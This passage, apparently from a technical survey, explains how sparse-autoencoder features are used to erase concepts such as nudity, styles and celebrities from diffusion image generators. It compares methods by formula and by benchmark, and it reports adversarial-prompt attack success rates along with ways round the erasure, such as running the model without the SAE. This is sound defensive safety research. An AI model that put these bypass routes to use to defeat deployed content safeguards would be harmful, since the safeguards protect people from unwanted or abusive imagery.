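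$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_c)} - \frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_{\neg c})}$$

(The original has a tiny constant in each denominator to prevent division by zero.) This is the RIEBench score applied to two collections of images instead of two regions. It equals a feature's share of the activation on images with the concept, minus its share on the other images.

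Take an invented SAE with only three features, and suppose the concept to erase is dogs.

| Feature | Mean activation on dog prompts | Mean activation on other prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Muzzle" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "Grass" | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| "Sky" | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The activations in each column add up to 1, so the means here are also the shares. Only the muzzle feature has a positive score, so it is the one to suppress. The grass feature is also fairly active on dog images, but it is more active on other images, and suppressing it would mostly damage those.

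The subtraction gives a score close to zero to a feature that is strongly active on every picture. Eval-Learn, a toolkit for testing erasers that has its own implementation of SAeUron, skips this step for concepts it has no stored features for. According to its documentation, the program generates 20 images of the concept, records the features at the tenth denoising step and takes those with the highest average activation. Without comparison images, a feature that is strongly active on every picture would rank near the top.

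A feature that is active almost everywhere can still get a positive score from the formula if it is slightly more active on dogs. Reversing such a feature would change nearly every image the model makes, so Cywiński and Deja suppress only the features with the highest scores.

The researchers computed the object scores from 80 prompts per object, with no style specified. For styles, they wrote 20 prompts, one for each object, such as a dog in aviator goggles piloting an airplane, and repeated them in every style. Because the Van Gogh images and the comparison images show the same 20 scenes, a feature for dogs has about the same share in both sets and scores near zero. The features that still score high should mostly represent style.

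For any given concept, most features score near zero and only a few score high. Each timestep has its own scores, so the list of features to suppress can change as the image forms. High scores are more common in early timesteps. For both cats and dogs, the ranking picks the same feature, one for animal heads, during the first ten timesteps.

### The edit rule

During generation, the SAE encodes every patch and the method changes the selected features. If $F_c$ is the set of features selected for concept $c$, and $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on the current patch, the new activation is

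$$f_i' = \begin{cases} \gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,f_i & \text{if } i \in F_c \text{ and } f_i > \mu(i,t,D) \\ f_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $D$ is the whole validation set, including examples with and without the concept, and $\gamma_c$ is the negative multiplier. The condition restricts the edit to patches where the feature is more active than usual, so the method needs no mask.

Suppose dogs make up one twentieth of the validation set. The muzzle feature's overall mean, which serves as the threshold, is 0.6/20 + 0.1 × 19/20 = 0.125. On a patch of lawn where the feature's activation is 0.05, the method doesn't change it. On a patch where a dog's face is forming, the activation is 0.8, so the method changes it to −1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48 with a multiplier of −1, or to −9.6 with a multiplier of −20. Plain ablation would set it to 0.

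The SAE's decoder directions all have length 1, because the researchers rescale them after every training step. The patch's vector therefore moves by the same amount as the feature's activation changes. Ablation moves it by 0.8, which removes exactly what the feature had contributed as evidence of a dog. At −1 the vector moves by 1.28. At −20 it moves by 10.4, thirteen times the original contribution, which adds a large component in the direction opposite to the muzzle feature's. Features are normally zero or positive, so the decoder was not trained on values like −9.6. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues later found that such edits push many activations outside their normal range and often corrupt the image.

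Cywiński and Deja describe the multiplier as "normalized" by the feature's average activation, but their formula multiplies by that average instead of dividing by it, so the strength of the edit depends on the feature's scale. If a second feature were half as active as the muzzle feature, with a mean of 0.3 and an activation of 0.4 on the patch, a multiplier of −1 would give −0.12, a quarter of the muzzle feature's −0.48. The same multiplier can thus be a strong edit for one feature and close to plain ablation for another, which may partly explain why objects need such different settings.

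To erase several concepts together, one adds their features to the list. The SAE itself doesn't change.

### Does the edit keep the reconstruction error?

As in SDXL Turbo, an SAE's reconstruction can change the image even when nobody edits a feature. The usual remedy is to compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ before the edit and add it back afterwards. With $d_i$ for the decoder direction of feature $i$, the result is

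$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x}) = x + \sum_{i \in F_c} (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

The correction preserves the SAE's error, the part of $x$ it failed to capture, so only the selected features change. On a patch where none of these features is above its threshold, $x'$ equals $x$ exactly. Without the correction, every patch loses this error at every timestep, even in images unrelated to the concept.

Published descriptions of SAeUron disagree on this point. Cywiński and Deja write that the decoding step works by "preserving the error term". Their pseudocode seems intended to do so, but it cannot run as printed because it adds the difference between the original and edited feature activations, which has 20,480 entries, to a vector with only 1,280. Passing that difference through the decoder first would fix the size mismatch, but it would also restore exactly what the edit had removed. The line most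 likely should have used $x - \hat{x}$ instead.

*Look But Don't Touch*, by Cassano and colleagues, instead describes SAeUron as replacing the activation with its SAE reconstruction, and its equations have no error term. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later eraser that uses SAeUron's score and edit rule, describes the method the same way. The Eval-Learn implementation, however, reconstructs the activations "with a residual correction to preserve unrelated structure".

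If a test of SAeUron leaves out the error term, some of the damage it finds may come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction rather than the negative multiplier. High retain accuracy doesn't show whether the error term was included, because a classifier may still recognise a cat in a picture that has lost some detail.

### Editing with and without the prompt

Classifier-free guidance runs the denoiser both with and without the prompt. Cywiński and Deja trained their SAEs only on activations from the pass with the prompt, but applied them to both passes during generation. Eval-Learn edits only the pass with the prompt.

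An equal shift in both passes mostly cancels out, as with the tiger texture in SDXL. Eval-Learn's default guidance scale is 7.5, which is $1 + w$ in the earlier formula. By the same linear estimate, shifting only the prompted pass has 7.5 times the effect of applying the same shift to both.

The gap is probably smaller in practice. The edit applies only where a feature is active, and in the pass without the prompt, the muzzle feature is unlikely to be active unless a dog is already visible in the noisy latent. If the eraser works from the first timestep, no dog appears there, so the edit mainly affects the prompted pass in both versions. Even so, a multiplier of −20 in one implementation may not have the same effect as −20 in the other.

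### How many features and how strong a push

The same setting, one feature per timestep and a multiplier of −1, was enough for all 50 styles. This fits the earlier block test, in which removing up.1.2 took away almost all of the style. If nearly everything about a style passes through one block, a small change there can have a large effect.

Objects needed separate tuning on the validation prompts. Cassano and colleagues list seven candidate multipliers for each object, from −1 to −30. The chosen settings use 1 to 30 features and multipliers from −5 to −30.

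Cywiński and Deja also published a sweep over both settings, with results averaged over three objects (cats, dogs and towers). The table shows part of the sweep, with unlearning accuracy in per cent. A multiplier of 0 is the same as ablation.

| Features suppressed | 0 | −5 | −10 | −20 | −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 61.3 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
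| 15 | 6.0 | 72.3 | 75.0 | 95.3 | 78.3 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.0 | 78.7 |

As the first column shows, setting as many as 30 of the highest-scoring features to zero left the object recognisable more than nine times out of ten. So the simplest method, dropping a concept's terms from the sum, hardly works for these objects. The remaining features, or the blocks that the method doesn't touch, are enough for the denoiser to draw a cat, so removing it requires a push in the opposite direction.

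The table also suggests that an object is spread over several features. Suppressing only one feature never reaches more than 63.3% at any multiplier in the full sweep, while suppressing 30 reaches 91.7% even at the mildest negative multiplier.

Stronger settings do some damage to other images, though not much as measured by the classifiers. With 30 features at −5, retain accuracy is 96.6% in-domain and 98.0% cross-domain. At −20, these fall to 93.2% and 93.4%. Neither falls below 91% in the sweep.

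Cywiński and Deja consider the method robust to these two settings outside the extremes. That fits the retain accuracies, but fits the unlearning accuracy less well. With 30 features, unlearning accuracy is 94.7% at a multiplier of −10, 80.0% at −15, 97.0% at −20 and 80.7% at −25. Each figure averages only three objects, so one of them could cause such a jump. The classifier may also contribute, since it can accidentally give the erased label to an image with no recognisable object. Whatever the cause, a user can't assume that a more negative multiplier removes more of the concept.

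### What it costs to run

Each SAE consists mainly of two matrices of 20,480 × 1,280 numbers and takes up about 0.2 gigabytes, against roughly 4 gigabytes for a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. Cywiński and Deja measured a slowdown of 1.92% during generation. (An earlier version of their paper put it at 10%.)

Most of the computation comes before that, in generating the training images and training the SAE for one to two and a half days. Fine-tuning methods repeat their training for each concept, but the same SAE can be used for all concepts, and a new one needs only scores and, for objects, a search for settings. The training set can also be much smaller than 81,600 images. In an experiment on styles, SAEs trained on between 100 and 1,000 images still gave good results, and the whole process took less time than any of the fine-tuning methods.

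The edit is an extra step in the generation process, so removing the SAE undoes it. This may be convenient for a company that runs the generator on its own servers, because it can turn erasure on for some users and off for others. Once the model's weights are public, the edit offers little protection, because anyone can run the generator without the SAE.

### Checking that features match their concepts

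One promised advantage over fine-tuning is that a person can inspect the features before suppressing them. Cywiński and Deja ran several such checks.

The researchers first tested whether the selected features can tell the benchmark's objects apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier compared an image's feature activations with those in the validation set and assigned the most common label among the five closest examples. They used activations from the pass without the prompt, so that the classifier could not rely on the prompt's text. With all 20,480 features, accuracy on objects rose as denoising progressed. With only the selected features, it was also high at most timesteps, although an earlier version of the paper reports an average of 1.9 selected features per object.

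For styles, one selected feature per style did about as well as all the features together. Accuracy began to climb only around the 30th of 100 timesteps, later than for objects. This agrees with Tinaz and colleagues' findings on when style edits take effect.

As a control, the experiment used the same number of features picked at random. These did worse than the selected features but clearly better than guessing. Cywiński and Deja take this as a sign that the SAE has learned meaningful visual features. It also means that features the method leaves alone contain information about an object, which is a drawback for erasure. The poor results of plain ablation also suggest this.

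Next, they laid heatmaps of the selected features over the generated images. Features for a style called Bricks were active on patches with the brick pattern and mostly inactive on the object in front of it. Features for butterflies were active on the butterfly, whatever the style or background. When shown similar images, GPT-4o described features for rabbits as responding to faces and ears, and a feature for waterfalls as responding to the "elongated vertical flow and white foamy appearance" of the water.

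These descriptions are more specific than the concepts. A feature for rabbit faces and ears may be inactive when the rabbit is seen from behind, and an eraser that relies on it could miss the rabbit. Researchers can see this in the heatmaps and add another feature, which is difficult to do with a fine-tuned model.

Heatmaps and classifiers show only that a feature is active when the concept is present. To test whether the features also influence the image, Cywiński and Deja ran the generator with an empty prompt and added the directions of a style's top-scoring features at every timestep. The images took on that style. This is good evidence that the style features do what their scores suggest, but the test only covers adding a style, and the RIEBench results show that removing something can be harder.

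### Concepts missing from the training data

All the results so far are for concepts with many examples in the SAE's training data. To test styles missing from that data, Cywiński and Deja trained another SAE on images in 25 of the 50 styles, chosen at random, and used it to erase all 50.

| Style to erase | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the SAE's training data | 99.76% | 99.23% | 98.48% |
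| Absent from the SAE's training data | 51.00% | 67.38% | 98.36% |

The paper stresses that the method still removes more than half of the styles it was not trained on, but the fall in IRA is at least as serious. For an unfamiliar style, the method failed about half the time and also spoiled about a third of the images in other styles. The likely explanation is that the SAE has no feature for the unfamiliar style, so the highest score goes to a feature that several styles share, and suppressing it weakens all of them. The CRA column shows that objects were hardly affected, so the suppressed feature still represents style.

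(The paper also has a row for all 50 styles together, with a CRA of 80.74%. This can't be an average of the two values in the table, and the paper doesn't explain it.)

The test was also easier than a real case of an unforeseen concept. Although the SAE had not been trained on the styles, the image generator had learned all 50, and the researchers had labelled example prompts for each one when they calculated the scores.

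For nudity, the researchers trained a separate SAE on 30,000 captions from COCO plus two prompts that ask for nudity. COCO captions describe things like kitchens, buses and people playing tennis, so without the extra prompts the training images might have shown too little bare skin for the SAE to form a feature for it. The small number of added prompts suggests that an SAE trained on ordinary images needs only a few extra prompts to cover another visual concept, though someone has to think of that concept before training starts.

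The concept also has to be something visible. SAeUron did little against broader categories such as hate and harassment. Cywiński and Deja attribute this to the SAE's features, which represent things with a definite look, such as cat ears and whiskers.

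## Removing a concept through text-encoder features

SAeUron suppresses features while the image is forming. Four other methods train an SAE on the text encoder and edit the encoded prompt before the denoiser reads it, so a prompt for a naked woman becomes closer to a prompt for a woman. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) subtracts all the features of a written description. *A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduces SNCE, which subtracts as few as one feature. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* introduces ItD (interpret then deactivate), which edits a prompt only if it seems to contain the concept. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) introduces CFS, which is designed to remove one person while keeping similar people.

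### One token instead of one patch

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, which pads or cuts every prompt to 77 tokens and passes them through 12 transformer layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers. Each vector is one training example for the SAE. The later hidden states also contain information from other words, so in "glass dog" the vector for "dog" also contains information about "glass".

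Training takes little compute because the encoder runs only once per prompt, while the denoiser runs at every timestep, and because it requires no image generation. The ItD SAE for celebrities and artists was trained on 57,000 short texts. At roughly 20 tokens each, that makes about 1.1 million vectors, compared with about a billion for SAeUron. Training took 56 minutes on one GPU, with the vectors computed during training rather than stored.

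Editing text-encoder features also hardly slows generation. Kim and Ghadiyaram measured 3.16 seconds per image with their edit and 3.02 without. Shivam and colleagues found no measurable slowdown for CFS, but in the same comparison SAeUron took 15.75 seconds per image and the unedited model took 9.52. That is a 65% slowdown, whereas Cywiński and Deja reported 1.92%. The gap suggests that Shivam and colleagues used a less efficient implementation of SAeUron.

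Editing the text encoder's output gives up spatial control. Every patch receives the same 77 vectors through cross-attention, so an edit can't be limited to one part of the picture, and there is no heatmap of where a feature acts. The four methods also use one edited prompt for all timesteps, so they can't remove a style only after the layout has settled. Kim and Ghadiyaram found that strong settings could change other objects. For example, adding winter to a scene with a tree and a bench also changed the style of the bench. As future work, they suggest letting users select a region.

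The table gives the main settings for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Encoder layer | SAE features | Features edited | Does the edit depend on the user's prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Steerers | 10 | 3,072 | All that the description activates | No |
| SNCE | 9 | 3,072 | 1, 10 or 20 | No |
| ItD | 9 | 524,288 | Those absent from a list of concepts to keep | Yes |
| CFS | 9 | Not reported | 48 | Yes |

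(The ItD paper calls its layer the eighth, but its numbering starts at zero.)

### Subtracting the same thing from every prompt

With Concept Steerers, the user describes the unwanted concept in words. For nudity the description is a list such as "naked, nude, bare, exposed, stripped, topless", followed by some body parts. The encoder turns this list into hidden states $x_C$, the SAE encodes them as feature activations $z_C$, and the decoder turns those into an offset for the user's prompt $x$:

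$$x' = x + \lambda\, W_{\text{dec}}\, z_C$$

A negative $\lambda$ removes the concept. Kim and Ghadiyaram use −0.5 for ordinary prompts and −0.7 for adversarial ones. They don't select features, and they skip the TopK step when steering because it discards information they found important. The offset can therefore contain many more than the 32 features per token that the SAE used in training, which makes it hard to describe the edit as removing a few nameable features.

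The offset can also be written without any features. If $e_C$ is the part of the description that the SAE fails to reconstruct, then

$$W_{\text{dec}}\, z_C = x_C - b_{\text{pre}} - e_C$$

so the method subtracts half of the description's own hidden states, after taking away a constant and the reconstruction error. Kim and Ghadiyaram tried subtracting $x_C$ as it stands, and correcting for only one of the two other terms. In their sample images all three variants left some nudity or damaged the picture. The SAE therefore seems to be useful here as a filter that cleans up the description.

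Steering greatly reduced nudity. NudeNet flagged 17.8% of the unedited model's images on I2P and 0.36% after steering, or about 17 of 4,703. A negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with the unwanted words, did nearly as well at 0.74%. The gap between the two methods was much larger on four collections of adversarial prompts, where the average attack success rate was 87.05% for the unedited model, 26.98% with a negative prompt and 4.28% with Concept Steerers.

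Kim and Ghadiyaram call their average the best, but MACE's average in their table is better, at 1.68%. However, MACE had a lower CLIPScore on COCO captions, 28.7 against 30.8 for Concept Steerers and 31.3 for the unedited model. The adversarial prompts came from fixed lists that earlier researchers had tuned against other models, so an attacker who tuned prompts against Concept Steerers itself might do better.

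A fixed offset has the advantage of working even when a prompt implies the concept without naming it. Most I2P prompts don't explicitly request nudity, and a method that edits every prompt doesn't need to detect which ones will produce it. The disadvantage is that harmless prompts get the same edit, though this seems tolerable for nudity. When 22 volunteers compared 50 pairs of safe images, they preferred the steered image 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%.

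The side effects are much less tolerable when the concept is a person. Shivam and colleagues used Concept Steerers to remove celebrities, and at full strength the CLIP match between image and prompt fell by 48% for the removed celebrity and by 45% for the other people and things they tested. A milder setting gave a much better overall balance between removal and preservation, but the faces of similar people still changed more than the face of the person to be removed. A description of one politician presumably activates many features that other politicians share, and Concept Steerers subtracts them all.

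SNCE tries to avoid this by subtracting only what is specific to the concept. A language model writes 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". For each feature, He and colleagues then compute

$$s_i = f_i \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the feature's activation on token $j$ (after scaling each token's activations to length 1), $N$ is the number of tokens and $f_i$ counts the tokens on which the feature is active. They discard every feature that is active on the prompts without the concept, and rank the rest by score. What they call a neuron is one of these SAE features, and not a neuron of the text encoder.

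The edit then subtracts the selected features at the strength they have in a description of the concept, multiplied by 0.8 for nudity. Here too, the amount does not depend on the user's prompt.

| Features subtracted | Body parts detected on I2P | FID on COCO captions | CLIPScore on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | – | 31.34 |
| 1 | 25 | 15.85 | 30.97 |
| 10 | 23 | 16.53 | 30.89 |
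| 20 | 17 | 16.64 | 30.87 |

FID here measures the distance from the unedited model's images, so the first feature achieves most of the removal and the others mainly add side effects. In SAeUron, by contrast, suppressing a single feature never removed an object reliably. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives some independent support for the idea that one feature can be enough, though it tested how well SAE features pick out concepts, which is easier than removing them. For 12 of 15 concepts in photographs and written reviews, a single feature of a TopK SAE did best. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 needed several.

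Nudity may also be unusually easy to remove. On I2P's violence prompts, SNCE reduced the share of violent images from 40.1% to 17.7%, while ESD reduced it to 16.7% and RECE, which edits the cross-attention weights directly, to 14.2%. With Concept Steerers, 43.73% of 750 adversarial prompts still produced violent images. Both methods define violence mainly by blood. He and colleagues pair "a photo of a bleeding man" with "a photo of a man", and a feature found this way may not respond to a fist fight or a burning village.

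The pairs can also go wrong when the removed word is part of a longer expression. To isolate knives, the language model turned "a pocket knife with red scales" into "a pocket with red scales". The second prompt describes a different object, so the comparison also picks up differences between a tool and a piece of clothing.

SNCE was weaker against attacks. The attack success rate on P4D, a set of 151 adversarial prompts, was 42.6% for SNCE and 1.99% for Concept Steerers. The two papers' results also differ for every eraser they both tested, so this gap may not mean that one feature is too few.

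| Attack success rate on P4D | According to He and colleagues | According to Kim and Ghadiyaram |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 63.3% | 9.27% |
| UCE | 80.2% | 29.93% |
| RECE | 64.7% | 21.77% |

Both papers use 151 prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same detector with the same threshold. Neither explains the gap, so comparisons are reliable only within a single table. In He and colleagues' table, SNCE is clearly the best. The I2P figures for both methods also call for caution, because their developers trained the SAEs on I2P prompts and then tested them on I2P.

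### Editing only the prompts that contain the concept

ItD takes the opposite approach and leaves most prompts alone. It first lists the features that are most active on any token of the concept's name, such as "Bill" and "Clinton". It does the same for a set of concepts to keep, and removes every feature that appears on both lists:

$$\hat F_{\text{target}} = F_{\text{target}} \setminus \bigcup_{r \in \text{retain}} F_r$$

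"Nudity" and "person", for example, both activate features for the human body. Suppressing those features would spoil ordinary pictures of people, so ItD keeps them. In the celebrity experiment, the retain set contained 100 other celebrities and 1,000 COCO captions. Like SAeUron, ItD can erase several concepts by combining their feature lists.

The edit scales the remaining features by a negative multiplier and decodes the result. A multiplier of −2 was enough for celebrities and artists in the sample images, while nudity needed −4. If the decoded vector always replaced the original, the SAE's reconstruction error would slightly change every prompt. ItD avoids this by also using the SAE as a classifier. It replaces the original hidden state $e$ with the edited reconstruction $\hat e$ only if the squared distance $\|e - \hat e\|^2$ is large.

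Suppose the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error is 2. For a prompt about a lighthouse, none of the suppressed features is active, so the distance stays at 2. For a prompt about Bill Clinton, one of them has an activation of 3, and a multiplier of −2 changes it to −6. That moves the vector by 9 and adds about 81 to the squared distance. Any threshold between 2 and 83 separates the two prompts. This also explains why stronger multipliers gave a better classifier. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its results on the multiplier only make sense in this direction.)

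*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* reports the following results for removing 50 celebrities at once. The first two columns show how often a celebrity detector recognised the person named in the prompt. The last column shows the FID between each edited model's images and the original model's, on 10,000 prompts people wrote for Stable Diffusion.

| Method | Removed celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | FID on users' prompts |
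|---|---|---|---|
| ItD | 0.00% | 89.12% | 0.91 |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 11.10 |
| ESD-x | 7.30% | 10.39% | 9.46 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.00% | 2.84% | 63.61 |

The unedited model also scores 89.12% on the other celebrities. ItD matches it exactly because the classifier passes those prompts through unchanged, and the same prompt and random seed give the same image. These 100 people were also in the retain set, so the users' prompts are the better test. Those prompts played no part in training the SAE or choosing the features.

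With a threshold that catches all the target prompts, the classifier correctly left just over 95% of users' prompts alone, so it edits a few unrelated prompts in every hundred. Missing a target prompt is a more serious mistake for an eraser, because a prompt below the threshold isn't edited at all. The celebrity test can't measure how common this is, because all its target prompts contain the person's name. None refers to Bill Clinton as the 42nd president, for example.

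The SAE's size may partly explain the clean separation. It has 524,288 features, or nearly one for every two training vectors, so it could come close to storing individual names. Smaller versions separated target prompts from others less well. The full SAE has about 805 million weights, nearly as many as the U-Net, but adds only 0.22% to the generation time.

ItD worked well on nudity overall, reducing the number of body parts detected on I2P from 743 to 18. (The paper prints the first total as 73, but the categories add up to 743.) Detections of male genitalia, however, rose from seven to ten, perhaps because the words used to choose the features ("nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual") mostly activate features for female bodies. CLIPScore on COCO captions fell from 31.02 to 30.42, whereas removing celebrities hadn't changed it. This suggests that the classifier fires on some ordinary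 captions when the concept overlaps with "person".

When ItD removed a painter's style in the middle layers of the encoder, the model sometimes produced a photograph of a person, although the original picture contained nobody. The painter's name probably activates some features for the style and others for a human name. Removing the style features would then leave the human-name features, which still lead the denoiser to generate a person.

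### Removing one person and keeping similar people

CFS also adjusts the edit to the prompt, but gradually instead of with an on/off switch. Shivam and colleagues trained one SAE in about two hours on 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. To remove Barack Obama, they divide these prompts into those that name him and the rest. At each token position $t$ they compute the average activation $\mu_{ti}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_{ti}$ of every feature $i$ in both groups, marked $f$ for forget and $r$ for retain. Each feature's score is

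$$S_i = \frac{\text{mean}_t\,(\mu^f_{ti} - \lambda_r\,\mu^r_{ti})}{\text{mean}_t\,(\sigma^f_{ti} + \sigma^r_{ti}) + \varepsilon}$$

with $\lambda_r = 0.1$ and a tiny constant $\varepsilon$. The denominator penalises features whose activation varies a lot from prompt to prompt. The 48 features with the highest scores define a direction $\hat d_t$ of length 1, which points from the average retained prompt towards the average Obama prompt. During generation, CFS measures how far each token lies in that direction and subtracts that amount:

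$$\alpha_t = \max\big((z_t - \mu^r_t)\cdot \hat d_t,\; 0\big)$$
$$h'_t = h_t - s\,\alpha_t\, W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat d_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the token's hidden state, $z_t$ its feature activations and $s$ a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose the token "Obama" lies 3 units beyond the retained average. CFS moves it back by 3 units at $s = 1$, which puts it at the average, and by 1.5 units at $s = 0.5$. If the token "portrait" lies slightly on the other side of the average, it doesn't change. Unlike SAeUron's negative multipliers, the edit can't overshoot the average along this direction. Because CFS only adds a correction to $h_t$, the SAE's reconstruction error has no effect on the prompt.

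The number of features needed to remove a concept depends on $\lambda_r$. In a test on Elon Musk, the main score was 0.001 with 30 features and 0.375 with 48, but with $\lambda_r = 1$, 20 features were enough for 0.360. When $\lambda_r$ is small, a feature that is active on every prompt can still rank highly, so many of the top 30 features probably contribute almost nothing to the direction. The true number of features behind a person may therefore be well below 48, but it is still far more than one, since the 5 or 10 best features had little effect at any setting.

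Shivam and colleagues removed eight people from the model and checked four similar people for each, along with nine general prompts such as "man in black suit". Their main score, AWUS, is the relative fall in CLIP match on the target's prompts minus the fall on all other prompts. FaceAWUS does the same with ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to measure how much the faces of the target and the similar people change.

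| Method | AWUS | FaceAWUS |
|---|---|---|
| CFS | 0.296 | 0.636 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.279 | −0.077 |
| ESD | 0.262 | 0.138 |
| SAeUron | 0.233 | 0.300 |
| UCE | 0.198 | 0.543 |

The difference between CFS and Concept Steerers is small on the first measure and very large on the second. The first uses CLIP, which responds to clothes and backgrounds as well as faces, so the second is probably more informative for removing a person. In a separate check, the average similarity between faces before and after the edit was 0.160 for targets and 0.760 for similar people, but these averages come from only 38 and 56 faces. ArcFace detected no face in 20.8% of the edited target images, so some edits may have removed the face along with the identity.

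The choice of similar people also made the test rather easy. For Barack Obama, they were Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln. But when Shivam and colleagues compared the encoder's vectors for the 100 celebrities, his nearest neighbour was Michelle Obama, who shares his surname and isn't in the published test. Her similarity to him was 0.574, against 0.394 for Biden. Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo, who were both in the test, have overlapping directions, and the paper acknowledges that removing one could affect the other.

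CFS can respond to a person the prompt describes without naming. The phrase "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that Elon Musk's name did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%, while Bill Gates's name produced little. In a sample image, CFS removed Musk from a portrait of the CEO of Tesla, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this works. The directions depend on the token's position and come from prompts that mention the name in similar places, so a long prompt that mentions Obama only at the end might get a much weaker edit.

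The most useful experiment for judging the SAE applied the same projection directly to the hidden states, without the SAE. This removed the target slightly better, with a CLIP fall of 0.399 compared with 0.387, and its AWUS was also slightly higher. But similar people kept only 0.722 of their face similarity, compared with 0.848 when the edit went through the SAE. CFS can therefore remove a person without an SAE, but it needs one to avoid altering similar people.

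With CFS, 0.47% of images generated from I2P prompts still contained nudity, as did 17.48% of those from MMA-Diffusion, one of the adversarial collections. Shivam and colleagues compare these figures with those for ESD and an older guidance method, but not with those for Concept Steerers. Kim and Ghadiyaram report 0.36% and 6.00% for Concept Steerers on the same two tests, and their figures for the other methods are identical to those of Shivam and colleagues. The projection that CFS uses to protect similar people seems to let more adversarial prompts through than the simpler subtraction in Concept Steerers.

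### Is it enough to edit the prompt?

The main argument for editing the text encoder is that the meaning of a prompt enters the image there. If the encoded prompt no longer contains a concept, the denoiser is much less likely to draw it. The ItD paper adds that many erasers that work on the U-Net change how cross-attention processes the text, which is an indirect way of doing the same thing. He and colleagues point out that the encoded prompt doesn't depend on the random noise, so for a given prompt the edit works on the same input for every seed.

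Kim and Ghadiyaram also give a practical reason, which is that many generators share a few text encoders, so one SAE could serve several generators. They steered Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1-dev, but trained a separate SAE for each, so they haven't yet shown that one SAE can be reused across generators.

The layer experiments suggest that the encoder represents these concepts in an editable form, at least from about layer 8 onwards. Concept Steerers removed nudity best at layer 10, and CFS removed Musk best at layer 9. For violence, Concept Steerers did about equally well at layers 10 and 12 but failed on more than 80% of the prompts at layer 8 or earlier. ItD's classifier worked at every layer, but edits at some early layers still left exposed chests in the images.

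In *PEAK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) object that editing the text only breaks the connection between words and a concept. The denoiser can still generate the concept, so adversarial prompts can bring it back. Their method instead uses SAE features to change the denoiser's weights.

Jiang and colleagues don't test any of the four text-encoder methods, so their evidence for this objection is indirect. The closest comparison in their tables is AdvUnlearn, which can also edit the text encoder. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 16.95% of the time, almost the same as the 16.10% against their own method. If they used the text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn, which they don't specify, this result counts against their objection. AdvUnlearn did have the lowest CLIPScore in the table, 23.96 against 26.63 for the unedited model, so its robustness came with a considerably worse match between images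 and prompts.

ItD offers more direct evidence. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 12.61% of attacks on ItD, compared with 21.13% on AdvUnlearn, 66.90% on MACE and 76.05% on ESD. The test may somewhat understate ItD's vulnerability, because the attack improves its prompts in small steps and an on/off classifier gives it little indication of which steps help. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that text edits are especially easy to get around.

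The argument from adversarial prompts also has a problem, because these prompts can reach the denoiser only through the text encoder. When one succeeds, the edited encoding must still contain something that leads to the concept, and a better edit could in principle remove it. SNCE's 42.6% on P4D shows that its single feature misses a lot, regardless of what the denoiser has learned.

The objection is much stronger for inputs that don't pass through the edited encoder. Someone with a copy of the generator can encode the prompt with an unedited copy of CLIP and pass the result to the denoiser. In image-to-image generation, which starts from a noisy version of an existing picture, the picture can supply the concept even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Shivam and colleagues accept this limit and intend CFS for companies that run the generator on their own servers.

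## Binding a concept to fewer features with supervised training

The SAEs described so far learned from activations alone, and their training does not assign each concept its own feature. A rabbit may be divided among a feature for ears, another for faces and several more, which researchers call feature splitting. This makes erasure laborious, because each concept needs its own search for the right number of features and the right strength. Two concepts may also share a feature, as cats and dogs share the one for animal heads in SAeUron, so suppressing dogs can also weaken cats. Several groups have tried to reduce these problems by giving the SAE concept labels during training.

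### One feature per concept

Cassano and colleagues presented SAEmnesia at ICML 2026. They assume that people who want to erase a concept can name it in advance. Training begins with an ordinary unsupervised SAE at block up.1.1. They use SAeUron's score to pick the best feature for each of UnlearnCanvas's 20 objects and 50 styles, then train further to strengthen the link between that feature and its concept.

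The labels come from the prompts, so they don't require a human annotator. If a prompt describes a rabbit in the Van Gogh style, its activations get the labels "Rabbits" and "Van Gogh". The labels are crude, because a patch of soil beside the rabbit gets the same ones as the rabbit's face.

The loss adds three terms to the usual SAE loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \beta\,(L_{\text{CA}} + \eta\,L_{\text{DC}}) + \lambda\,L_1$$

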